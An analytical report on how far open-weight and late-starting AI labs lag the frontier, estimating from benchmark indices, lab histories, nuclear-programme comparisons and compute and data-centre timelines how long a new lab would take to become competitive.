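The discrepancy comes mainly from how Epoch AI handles uncertain scores. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and compares the open model with earlier frontier models in each version. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the versions, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up. When Epoch AI instead requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rises from four months to six.

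The remaining difference of 0.4 months is well within the error of the estimate. The 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or 5.6 to 8.8 months at 15 points a year.

Counting a shortfall of up to 3 points as a draw would cut Kimi K2.6's measured lag from five months to two and a half. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026, a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Under the 3-point rule, it would draw with Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), and the first model clearly ahead of it would be GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February.

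Epoch AI's lenient rule is reasonable for estimating when open models have plausibly caught up, but it is a poor test for a lab with a three-month limit because it favours models with uncertain scores. A lab that published few test results would have a wide range of possible scores, and therefore a better chance of winning 5% of the comparisons. The invented lab should use the strict rule and show the uncertainty separately.

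### Training for the test and uneven strengths

Developers can raise a public score by training on similar questions or by choosing the version of a model that scores best. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it eight months behind. DeepSeek and CAISI agreed fairly closely on familiar public tests. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on an unpublished software test (44% against 78%) and a restricted set of abstract puzzles (46% against 79%).

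CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick those on which V4 Pro did badly. It also ran the model on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of the company's published scores, so a faulty set-up probably does not explain V4 Pro's results. Faulty hosting is a bigger concern for the comparison of 17 benchmarks, because testers often keep their questions secret by running open models through outside companies, some of which may serve the models badly.

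Training for the test may not explain the whole difference. In the unpublished software test, a model has to rewrite a whole program in another language, which is a longer job than a competition problem, so V4 Pro may be weaker at long tasks. That weakness would matter just as much for a lab that wants to be competitive at AGI.

Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in October 2026. In November the firm rebuilt the index so that labs cannot train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. By December Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). But Anthropic and OpenAI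 had released stronger models in the meantime, so the new tests may account for only part of that gap.

A follower can also be level with the leaders in one skill and far behind in a closely related one. The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* include several examples:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
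| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| Program Bench (coding) | 31.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 38.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 74.7 | 100 | 91.0 |

Its predecessor was similarly uneven. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did in about 20 cases. The agencies warn that their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is especially uncertain because it is based on this one benchmark.

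Because AGI must be able to do nearly all cognitive work, a lab's weakest fields will probably determine when it reaches AGI. The forecaster should report the lab's lag in those fields alongside its overall lag.

### Models that outsiders can't see

Every lag so far compares dates of release or announcement. Internal use before those dates changes the true distance between two labs only if one holds its models back longer than the other:

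true lag = measured lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Anthropic, for instance, held back Mythos Preview for six weeks. If a follower releases its models as soon as they are ready, a measured lag of three months behind Anthropic would be a true lag of almost four and a half months. If both labs hold back their models for six weeks, the measured lag is correct.

The general public waited longer still. Anthropic first announced Mythos Preview as part of a restricted programme and released Claude Fable 5, a model of roughly equal capability, on 9 June. With Moonshot's forecast date of 23 December unchanged, the forward lag depends on where the count begins:

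- From internal use on 24 February, it is 9.9 months.
- From the announcement on 7 April, it is 8.6 months.
- From the release of Fable 5 on 9 June, it is 6.5 months.

The choice of date therefore changes the result by more than three months, almost the width of scaling01's interval. A lab can count from public release if it wants to win customers, but it should count from internal use if it wants to be close when somebody builds AGI, since a company may have AGI for weeks before anyone announces it.

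Restricted models also distort the table of companies. The table puts Anthropic 1.8 months behind on 16 April, nine days after the company announced a model that scaling01 estimated to be stronger than any in the table. In July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. The companies released models with those names at the start of September, but nobody outside them knows when the models were ready.

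Labs that are behind hold back capability too. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The released version solves 81% of the problems on one of Moonshot's own security tests. An unrestricted version solved 90.5%, according to Metro Libre. Judging Moonshot by its released model therefore makes it look further behind in cybersecurity than it is.

### What open-weight models can tell a late starter

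Researchers study open-weight models partly because anyone can test them, and most of the figures above describe Chinese companies that publish their weights. Few of these companies are newcomers. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and it has released language models since 2021. Z.ai had been building language models for five years when its GLM-5.1 came out eight months behind the frontier.

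The average lag of the best open model also reflects only whichever of many labs is ahead at the time. In April 2026 that was Moonshot, which was five months behind, while Z.ai was eight. A new lab can't count on being the most successful follower, so the lags of individual companies are a better guide.

Amazon Ergo is a useful comparison because Amazon does not lack money. Raschka found that Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other open models he measured ranged from 71 days behind for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

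Most of the broad measurements made in 2026 put established followers three to eight months behind. The invented lab will have no earlier models to build on, so its first will probably be further behind. Its assumed starting lag of 18 months is close to Meta's position just before Muse Spark.

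## Learning from earlier late starters

In April 2026, only nine months after reorganising its AI work, Meta cut its lag from about 20 months to about three with one model, Muse Spark. Most other late starters took much longer, and several never got close, though Meta's speed looks encouraging for a lab that expects to begin 18 months behind. A forecaster can use how long these comparable projects took to estimate the lead time without a build schedule.

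### Seven labs that started behind

The table shows when each lab began, when it released its first general model, and when it first released one within six months and within three months of the frontier. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI's scores of May 2026. The lags are interpolated between frontier models, so they can be about a month longer than lags counted from the first model at the follower's level. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo came out after those scores, so their entries use Raschka's figures from the Progress Index.

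| Lab | Start | First general model | Within six months | Within three months | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | leader, December 2026 |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok, November 2023 | Grok 2, December 2024 | Grok 4, July 2025 | behind Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Kimi, October 2023 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 3 months behind, December 2026 |
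| Mistral | April 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | not yet | over 3 months behind, December 2026 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | DeepSeek LLM, November 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 8 months behind, April 2026 |
| Amazon | 2023 or earlier | Titan, 2023 | Ergo, December 2026 | not yet | 6 months behind, December 2026 |
| Meta (restart) | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark | Muse Spark | about 3 months behind, April 2026 |

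The four labs that opened in 2023 all had a first model within eight months, but these models were far from competitive. Mistral 7B scores 111 on the ECI, 15 points below GPT-4, which was released six months earlier. xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek needed another 14 to 37 months to get within three months of the frontier. Backers can therefore infer little about the lead time from a quick first release, because most of the lead time came afterwards.

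Some of the dates depend on which index is used, or on later revisions to its scores. DeepSeek-R1 was 2.6 months behind by the ECI but 130 days, or more than four months, by the Progress Index. Muse Spark was 2.9 months behind in the May edition, but Epoch AI's later revision of its score would put it outside the three-month limit. Kimi K3.1 Pro qualifies only by the Progress Index. Only Anthropic and xAI clearly met the limit. Claude 3 Opus took the lead, and Grok 4 matched the best model of its day.

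On 3 December no open-weight model was closer to the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind and outside the limit, so the open models from Mistral and Xiaomi were outside it too. Xiaomi, a phone maker, released its first open MiMo model in April 2025.

Moonshot has closed the gap most steadily. Its lag was 7.3 months with Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, 6.3 with K2.5 in January, 5.8 with K2.6 in April and about 5.3 with K3 in July 2026. It gained two months on the leaders in a little over eight months, so it made about 1.2 months of frontier progress per calendar month. The rate of 1.5 assumed for the invented lab is optimistic by that standard. However, K3's score is scaling01's estimate, and every score has an error of several points.

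Meta moved faster. At the end of June 2025, its best model was about eleven months behind the frontier. Nine months later, its Muse Spark model matched the frontier of January 2026. Meta had therefore covered more than 17 months of the leaders' progress in that time, about 1.9 times their speed. It already had data centres, engineers and several generations of Llama models when it restarted.

Even with its money and chips, Amazon took more than three and a half years to get from its first Titan models to announcing Ergo, which Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* describes as a first step towards more capable frontier models. In results that Amazon (2026) published, Ergo beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 74 to 71 on the public coding test DeepSWE. On a set of its own software tasks that Amazon kept out of training, Ergo scored 65 and Opus 5.5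 scored 85.

### The labs that did not arrive

Investors who back new labs often point to OpenAI and Anthropic. Radical Ventures, which has stakes in several new labs, calls the two companies "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier. But it counts more than 40 new labs, which together raised $40 billion in three years, and expects most of them to fail to reach it. It predicts that some will sell their staff and technology to a larger company and others will run out of money.

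A forecaster who looks only at how long successful labs took will underestimate the time needed, because that sample leaves out the labs that were slow or failed. The table above has this survivorship bias, since it mostly lists labs that became well known through their models.

Several other companies belong in the record:

- Inflection opened in 2022, raised more than $1 billion and released several models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff.
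- Apple presented its own foundation models in June 2024. In January 2026 it agreed to base the next generation on Google's Gemini.
- Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models and introduced its first large model of its own, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025.
- Safe Superintelligence has released no model in two and a half years.
- Thinking Machines and Reflection have released models, but their first ones were well short of the frontier.

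Apple and Microsoft could always use a partner's model instead, and neither has a clear date when it started trying to match the leaders. Without them, the sample has eleven labs. Five of the eleven (45%) have at some point come within three months of the frontier.

| Lab | Months from start | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (restart) | 9 | arrived |
| DeepSeek | 18 | arrived |
| Thinking Machines | 22 | still trying |
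| Inflection | 24 | broke up |
| xAI | 28 | arrived |
| Safe Superintelligence | 30 | still trying |
| Reflection | 33 | still trying |
| Anthropic | 37 | arrived |
| Moonshot | 44 | arrived |
| Mistral | 44 | still trying |
| Amazon | 44 or more | still trying |

The median for the five labs that arrived is 28 months. The other six are also informative, because each worked for a certain time without arriving. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, accounts for both groups. At each arrival, it multiplies the share of labs still on their way by the fraction of the remaining labs that did not arrive at that point.

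Meta arrived first, when eleven labs were in the count, which leaves 10/11. DeepSeek's arrival leaves 9/10 of that. Thinking Machines then leaves the count at 22 months, since nobody knows what it will do later, while Inflection stays in because it will never arrive. Eight labs therefore remain when xAI arrives, five when Anthropic does and four when Moonshot does:

10/11 × 9/10 × 7/8 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.43

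An estimated 57% of labs have arrived after 44 months. The share first passes one half at that point, so the median is 44 months. Leaving out the labs that haven't arrived yet would lower the estimate by 16 months. Leaving out Meta, whose restart hardly resembles a new company, doesn't change the median.

Eleven cases give a rough estimate, which depends mostly on which labs are included. If Radical Ventures' 40 new labs replaced the three of them already in the sample, five of about 48 labs would have arrived, or roughly one in ten. That figure is too low, because many of these labs are very young and some are not building language models. But 45% is probably too high for a lab that nobody has heard of yet.

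The labs still trying also differ greatly in how close they are to the leading models. Amazon's announcement compares Ergo with other models on twelve tests of coding, science and office work. The table below shows on how many of these tests each open-weight model beats GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest line in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

| Model | Wins against GPT-5.5 | Wins against GPT-6 Astra |
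|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 12 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Beam (Reflection) | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

By this count, Thinking Machines roughly matched a seven-month-old model in December, only 22 months after the company opened. FutureSearch's median forecast for the company's first frontier model is January 2032, which now looks late, although that forecast is for a place in the top five, a harder standard than a seven-month lag. The evidence is limited because most of the tests involve coding or using software tools, and a competitor ran many of them. GPT-5.5 also did surprisingly badly on some, scoring 9 points on a software test where Claude Opus 4.8 scored 31.

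### xAI's fast rise and its rebuild

xAI best shows what money can and can't do for a new lab. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and it released its first Grok model eight months later. By the ECI, Grok 2 was 5.4 months behind in December 2024 and Grok 3 was 3.9 months behind in February 2025. In July 2025 Grok 4 scored 147.4, a hair above the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3. A later edition of the index keeps OpenAI in front throughout that summer, so a tie is the safest reading. xAI had drawn level in 28 months.

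xAI did so with an enormous amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, released four weeks earlier, took about a hundredth of that and scored slightly higher, at 139.9 against 139.2. DeepSeek had also started four months later than xAI. The extra compute may have let xAI's researchers move faster than they otherwise could have, but DeepSeek's result shows that a late starter could reach the same level with far less.

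xAI's high point came in late 2025, when two Grok models beat Gemini and ChatGPT on various benchmarks, according to Mint. Google's Gemini 3 soon overtook them. In March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right the first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. The company had failed to produce a coding tool that could compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Only two of the eleven co-founders were left, and Musk was going back through rejected job applications to find people he should have hired.

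The benchmark scores from those weeks look much better than Musk's description, but a lab can score well on an index and still lack the product and staff to keep up. Grok 4.20, released in February 2026, scored 154.3 on the ECI, about two months behind the frontier. The 90% interval around that score is almost 13 points wide, and its lower end corresponds to a lag of seven months. A user on X had also put xAI seven months behind, and Musk replied that it would catch up by the end of the year.

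The rebuild produced results, but it did not give xAI the promised lead. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on one index, according to iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026). SpaceX had acquired xAI in February. Claude Fable 5, which held the ECI record at the time, was probably a harder rival. scaling01 reports that in Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks but Fable 5 on only 12.

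*Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that on 10 November Musk conceded that his next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He expected Grok 5 to surpass Opus 5.5 in two or three months. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so even if he is right, the forward lag will be 3.6 to 4.6 months. His forecast also moves the catch-up from 2026 to 2027. By then Opus 5.5 will be an outdated benchmark, because Anthropic released the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

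Musk says xAI fell behind because it grew too fast on poor foundations. Some evidence supports this. In 2026 its engineers replaced much of the software used for reinforcement learning and for running finished models, and spent considerable time cleaning training data. But Musk had just dismissed many of his co-founders, so he had reasons to blame the original design. The leading labs had also sped up, so xAI could have fallen behind without getting any worse.

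If the invented lab hires quickly and builds its systems in a hurry, it may save months before its first model but lose them later, when it is trying to catch up. A schedule that ends when the lab first gets a competitive score leaves out that later delay.

### Reaching the frontier and staying there

Other labs slipped further than xAI. The table pairs each lab's closest approach with a later release, using the same interpolated lags.

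| Lab | Closest approach | Lag | Later release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, before its restart | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 2.2 months | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 8.2 months |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 3.5 months | Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 | 8.3 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.6 months | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 7.8 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | took the lead | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 5.5 months |

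Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek each went from roughly three months behind to about eight in less than a year. Measuring from each lab's best moment slightly exaggerates the decline, since a lucky score is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. But all three fell back by about five or six months, which is too much for luck alone to explain.

OpenAI began the shift to reasoning models in September 2024. Meta and Mistral missed it, and neither Llama 4 Maverick nor Mistral Medium 3 was a reasoning model. DeepSeek copied the method within months, and R1 scored highly because of it, but the company still fell behind. These labs reached the frontier with one good idea, borrowed or original, but they needed a steady supply of new ideas to stay there.

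Anthropic itself would have failed the three-month standard for part of 2025. From May to November, its main releases were between 3.6 and 5.5 months behind on the ECI. During those months it was building its position in coding, its chosen focus, and a broad index like the ECI gives coding limited weight. Claude Opus 4.6 brought it back to within a month of the frontier in February 2026. A lab can therefore fall more than three months behind and recover, provided it has the customers and money to keep operating.

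Of the eleven labs in the sample, only Anthropic has clearly passed the stricter test, which requires a lab's next two main models to also be within three months of the frontier. It passed in October 2024, when the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 2.3 months behind, about 45 months after the company began and eight months after it first took the lead. DeepSeek failed with its next release, an update of V3 that was six months behind. Moonshot and Meta have too few models since they first reached the frontier to judge, and xAI's record is too uncertain.

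A single good release in the years before AGI doesn't ensure that the invented lab will be competitive on the day AGI arrives. Its backers should either use the stricter test or plan for the lab to become competitive some months early, so that it has time to recover from a bad model.

### State projects

Governments have entered technological races late before, and nuclear weapons are the usual comparison. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the intervals between nuclear powers, along with those in rocketry and spaceflight, to ask how far ahead the first project to build a superintelligence might be. In such races, he finds, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest follower. Later followers took much longer:

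| Country | First fission bomb | Years after the US | First two-stage hydrogen bomb | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | November 1957 | 5.0 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | August 1968 | 15.8 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | June 1967 | 14.6 |

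These intervals are forward lags, which are a poor guide to how long a project takes. Britain tested its first bomb more than seven years after the United States did, but less than six years after deciding to build one in January 1947. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its all-out effort in August 1945, helped by spies who supplied the American design.

The frontier also moved. Four weeks after Britain tested its first fission bomb, the United States exploded the first hydrogen bomb, and Britain needed another five years to match it. China was slow to build its first fission bomb but then took only 32 months to get to a hydrogen bomb, a step that had taken the United States 87 months, so China's relative speed was 2.7. China was still more than 14 years behind the United States when it tested its hydrogen bomb, because it had started so late.

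Nuclear programmes are only a partial guide to AI. China's case shows that a follower can move much faster than the leader did once it knows the goal is achievable. But a country with a working bomb has most of what it wanted even if a rival's is better, whereas a lab with an old model has little to offer that customers can't buy elsewhere. Nuclear programmes also worked in secret, with materials that few could obtain. AI companies sell access to their models and lose staff to competitors. This is probably the main reason AI followers trail by months instead of years. Bostrom's intervals would become more relevant if governments closed the leading labs to outsiders.

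Heavy spending can make up for a late start once researchers can divide the remaining work, a stage that Levin and Maas call the "runway". After reaching its runway, the Manhattan Project took about three and a half years and the Apollo programme eight. If the last step to AGI is one unexpected theoretical discovery, there may be no runway, and money will help very little.

They list signs that a field has reached the runway. Researchers can name the remaining problems, predict how performance rises with compute and data, try several approaches at once and get quick results. Labs also start to raise far more money. AI shows many of these signs today, and the frontier labs alone have raised nearly $400 billion, by Radical Ventures' count. But the signs can be misleading. From 1983 to 1993, the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing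 Initiative, trying to build something like AGI. DARPA believed the field was ready decades before it was.

The argument's assumptions about funding are also dated. Levin and Maas imagined a state project with 10 to 100 times the resources of any existing one, far beyond what companies could afford. They estimated that the American equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak spending would be about $80 billion a year. Private labs now work with sums on that scale, so a government that spent that much could no longer expect to far outspend the leaders. It would also need the same chips and engineers as everyone else.

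South Korea's plan shows that spending as a share of national income is a poor guide to whether a country can compete. If private investors match the government's 4.7 trillion won, the total would be roughly a third of one percent of the country's GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's share of the American economy. But that total is about $7 billion, less than Safe Superintelligence alone has raised.

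National programmes have so far produced models well behind the frontier. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute built Falcon-40B, which Epoch AI dates to March 2023, the same month as GPT-4. It scores 103.5 on the ECI, more than 22 points below GPT-4 and about 6 below Meta's largest Llama model from the month before. In South Korea's first contest, the ministry chose five teams in 2025 and dropped two the following January, including Naver Cloud, which had used components of a Chinese model. The European Union backs OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 institutions that began in February 2025 with €37 million, a small fraction of the cost of one leading model.

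These results are poor evidence of what a state could achieve with a serious attempt. Each programme had far less money than a leading lab, and the Korean and European programmes split theirs among many participants. No government has yet funded a single project on the scale of the frontier labs, so the record of private labs remains the better guide to how long such a project would take.

### When the clock really started

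Founders of new labs often have years of relevant experience, which shortens the time to a first model but isn't counted when that time is measured from the founding date. Anthropic's seven founders came from OpenAI, where several had worked on GPT-3, so they already knew how to train a large model. Mistral's founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind, and two of them had helped build the first Llama. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 founders of new labs who came from DeepMind alone.

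DeepSeek's figure of 18 months is the most misleading in the sample, because the company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips by 2021. DeepSeek-R1 came out more than three years after that. Meta's figure of nine months leaves out its previous decade of AI research and its data centres, which are some of the largest in the world. Amazon also had an advantage, since it designs its own chips. None of the three figures is a fair estimate of the whole lead time for a lab that has yet to order its chips when its funding arrives.

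xAI is the closest match to the invented lab. It had ample money early and no parent company with an idle cluster, and it set out to build a general model at the frontier. It also had one of the best-known founders in the world to attract staff, and it built its computing capacity unusually fast. Anthropic and Moonshot resemble the invented lab in that they began without a parent's data centres, but both had to raise money in stages, which probably slowed them down. Safe Superintelligence is similar too, and its silence makes it impossible to say how far it has come.

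The leading labs also improved more slowly while xAI was catching up than they do now. The frontier rose about 21 points on the ECI in the 28 months from March 2023 to July 2025. In the 28 months from January 2027, it would rise 33 points at a rate of 14 a year, or 47 at the past year's rate of 20. A lab that started then and repeated xAI's progress exactly would therefore end up well short of the frontier.

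If the invented lab took 28 months, as xAI did, it would first come within three months of the frontier on 1 May 2029. The median of 44 months, which counts the unfinished cases, gives 1 September 2030. The worked example in the first section, based on assumptions about build time and relative speed, gives 1 January 2031, four months later. The historical record suggests that the 2031 date is a reasonable central case for a well-funded lab, and that 2029 would need both xAI's resources and a faster pace than xAI managed.

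## Estimating the time to a first general model

To judge whether a new lab is on course after ten months, a backer needs a build schedule that divides the work into steps and gives the length of each in months. Knowing that xAI took 28 months to catch up with the leaders isn't enough. The schedule here is for a first model as good as the best one on sale on the funding date. The models that the labs of 2023 released within eight months fell far short of this standard.

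### Which steps have to wait

A new lab can hire people, obtain chips, write its training software and collect data at the same time. It can't train a large model until it has all four. Pre-training must then follow the main experiments, and reinforcement learning must follow pre-training. Project planners call the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another the critical path, and its length is the build time:

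build time = the longer of team and compute + experiments + pre-training + reinforcement learning and testing

Spending more saves time only if it shortens a step on this path. Suppose a lab needs five months to hire its team and six to get its chips. If it pays more to hire everyone in three months, it saves no time. If it pays more to get the chips in three, it saves one month, because it then has to wait for its team.

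Software and data add no time to the schedule as long as engineers finish them before the chips arrive. Poor work on either causes delays later, as it did in xAI's rebuild.

There is little evidence on how long hiring takes. Discovery Loop had 43 staff within about four months of opening, but Google's former chief scientist founded it. Six months is a fair allowance for lesser-known founders.

### Renting chips

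Renting is usually the quickest way to get compute. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX, which would phase them in during May and June. So chips can arrive within two months if the owner has already built a cluster and can spare part of it. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. At the same price per chip, 110,000 chips would cost about $420 million a month, or $5 billion a year. OpenAI has committed about ten times that yearly amount to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

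Few owners have that much capacity to spare. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in spring 2026 cloud companies had no chips left to rent on demand, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 older chips, half had none. Clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 Nvidia GB300 chips mostly go to AI labs on four- or five-year contracts. SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals, so it gains if buyers feel they must hurry, but it also sees what is available.

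A newcomer that signed a contract that spring would have waited about five months for the chips and perhaps another month to get the whole cluster working. This supports six months as the central estimate. The market could be quite different in January 2027. SemiAnalysis' *How to price a GPU loan* identifies the bottleneck as data centres in 2025, chip production in early 2026 and financing by mid-2026. If financing is still the main obstacle, a lab that already has its money will have an advantage over buyers who need to borrow.

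The terms of a compute lease also affect the schedule. After the first three months, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their lease with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX tells investors that it could take the capacity back for its own projects. A pre-training run can last 90 days, so a lab on the same terms that received notice as pre-training began could lose its cluster before reinforcement learning. If the owner also trains models, the lab should pay for a longer notice period.

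### Building a data centre

A lab that can't rent enough compute has to build its own cluster, which is usually slower. The fastest published build times come from xAI, now part of SpaceX. SpaceX reports that the first Colossus cluster took 122 days and the first Colossus 2 cluster took 91. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips, says training on Colossus started 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI started both projects with existing buildings, the first of which was an empty factory.

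These times also depend on when the count starts. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which draws on satellite images and company filings, workers began clearing land on 28 February 2025 and the first cluster came online around 19 October, 233 days later. If Epoch AI's end date is right, SpaceX's 91 days began around 20 July, almost five months after workers started clearing the land.

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took about twice as long. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, land clearing began in May 2024 and the first building became fully operational in September 2025. The last two of the site's eight buildings probably opened around 1 November 2026. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks in June 2025, so filling the first building took about three months.

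| Site | Start of the count | Months to the first cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, SpaceX's figure | not stated | 3 |
| Colossus, SpaceX's figure | not stated | 4 |
| Colossus 2, Epoch AI's dates | land clearing | 8 |
| Abilene, Epoch AI's dates | land clearing | 16 |
| 100-megawatt site on open land, industry benchmark cited by SpaceX | not stated | about 24 |

xAI's times are exceptional, and one fast project says little about a company's usual speed. In a review of 138 data centres due to open in 2025, SynMax's *Data center construction trends 2025-2027* found that Meta had built the fastest one, but that its average across 11 projects was slower than the industry's.

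Waiting for power can delay a data center even after its buildings are finished. xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval sooner there, and added a large bank of batteries. Abilene had a 200-megawatt substation, enough for the first two buildings, before anyone cleared the land, but its larger substation did not look complete until July 2026. A lab can choose a site based on its power supply because distance from customers matters little. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a model takes far longer to process a request than the data takes to cross the globe.

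Even builders with ample money finish late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) projected that Colossus 2 would reach one gigawatt of total power in February 2026 and Abilene in July. Epoch AI's later figures put Colossus 2 at that level between April and June and Abilene around November, two to four months late. Adding four months to the central wait of six gives ten months, a reasonable slow case for a lab that rents. A lab that builds on open land should allow at least 16 months.

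### Experiments

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much three companies spend on experiments before a large training run. They compared each company's spending on research compute with the cost of the final training runs for the models it released.

| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
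|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, basic research, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. That is a lower limit, since Denain and Wu could not also remove the Hailuo experiments from the total. All these figures are shares of spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the cost, because chips stand idle more often during them.

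These shares don't convert directly into months, because labs run experiments and final training side by side, and some of the experiments are for later models. If final training takes four and a half months and uses 22.6% of the compute, a lab that did one thing at a time on its whole cluster would need another 15 months for experiments.

In the central schedule below, the lab has its main cluster for nine months before release, and final training takes about half of that time. If the final runs use 45% of the chips and experiments use the rest, their share of the compute is close to MiniMax's:

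4.5 months ÷ 9 months × 45% = 22.5%

To match OpenAI's share, a lab could use only 19% of its chips for the final runs. If it orders just enough chips for its largest run, it will have to stop experimenting while the run lasts, so it should order at least twice as many.

Extra chips let researchers test more ideas at once, but they often need the results of one round to design the next. If a round takes three weeks, a lab can complete only four in three months, however many chips it has. A follower should be able to skip some rounds by learning from the leaders. Denain and Wu looked for this effect, but the evidence was unclear. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, but Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's.

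### The main pre-training run

Published evidence on the length of pre-training is loose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives "weeks or months", and Epoch AI assumes three months when it discusses how quickly a follower could copy a new model. A lab can calculate its own figure by rearranging the formula that Denain and Wu use to price a run:

run time = operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

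Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu use a range of 15% to 35% for pre-training. They chose it for the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower memory and connections, so a lab with better hardware should achieve higher utilisation.

Suppose the invented lab rents the equivalent of 278,000 H100 chips, the size of Colossus 2's first cluster, and uses 45% of them, or 125,000, for its main run. Each can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. To repeat the 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3, the lab would need:

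- 94 days at 35% utilisation
- 218 days at 15% utilisation

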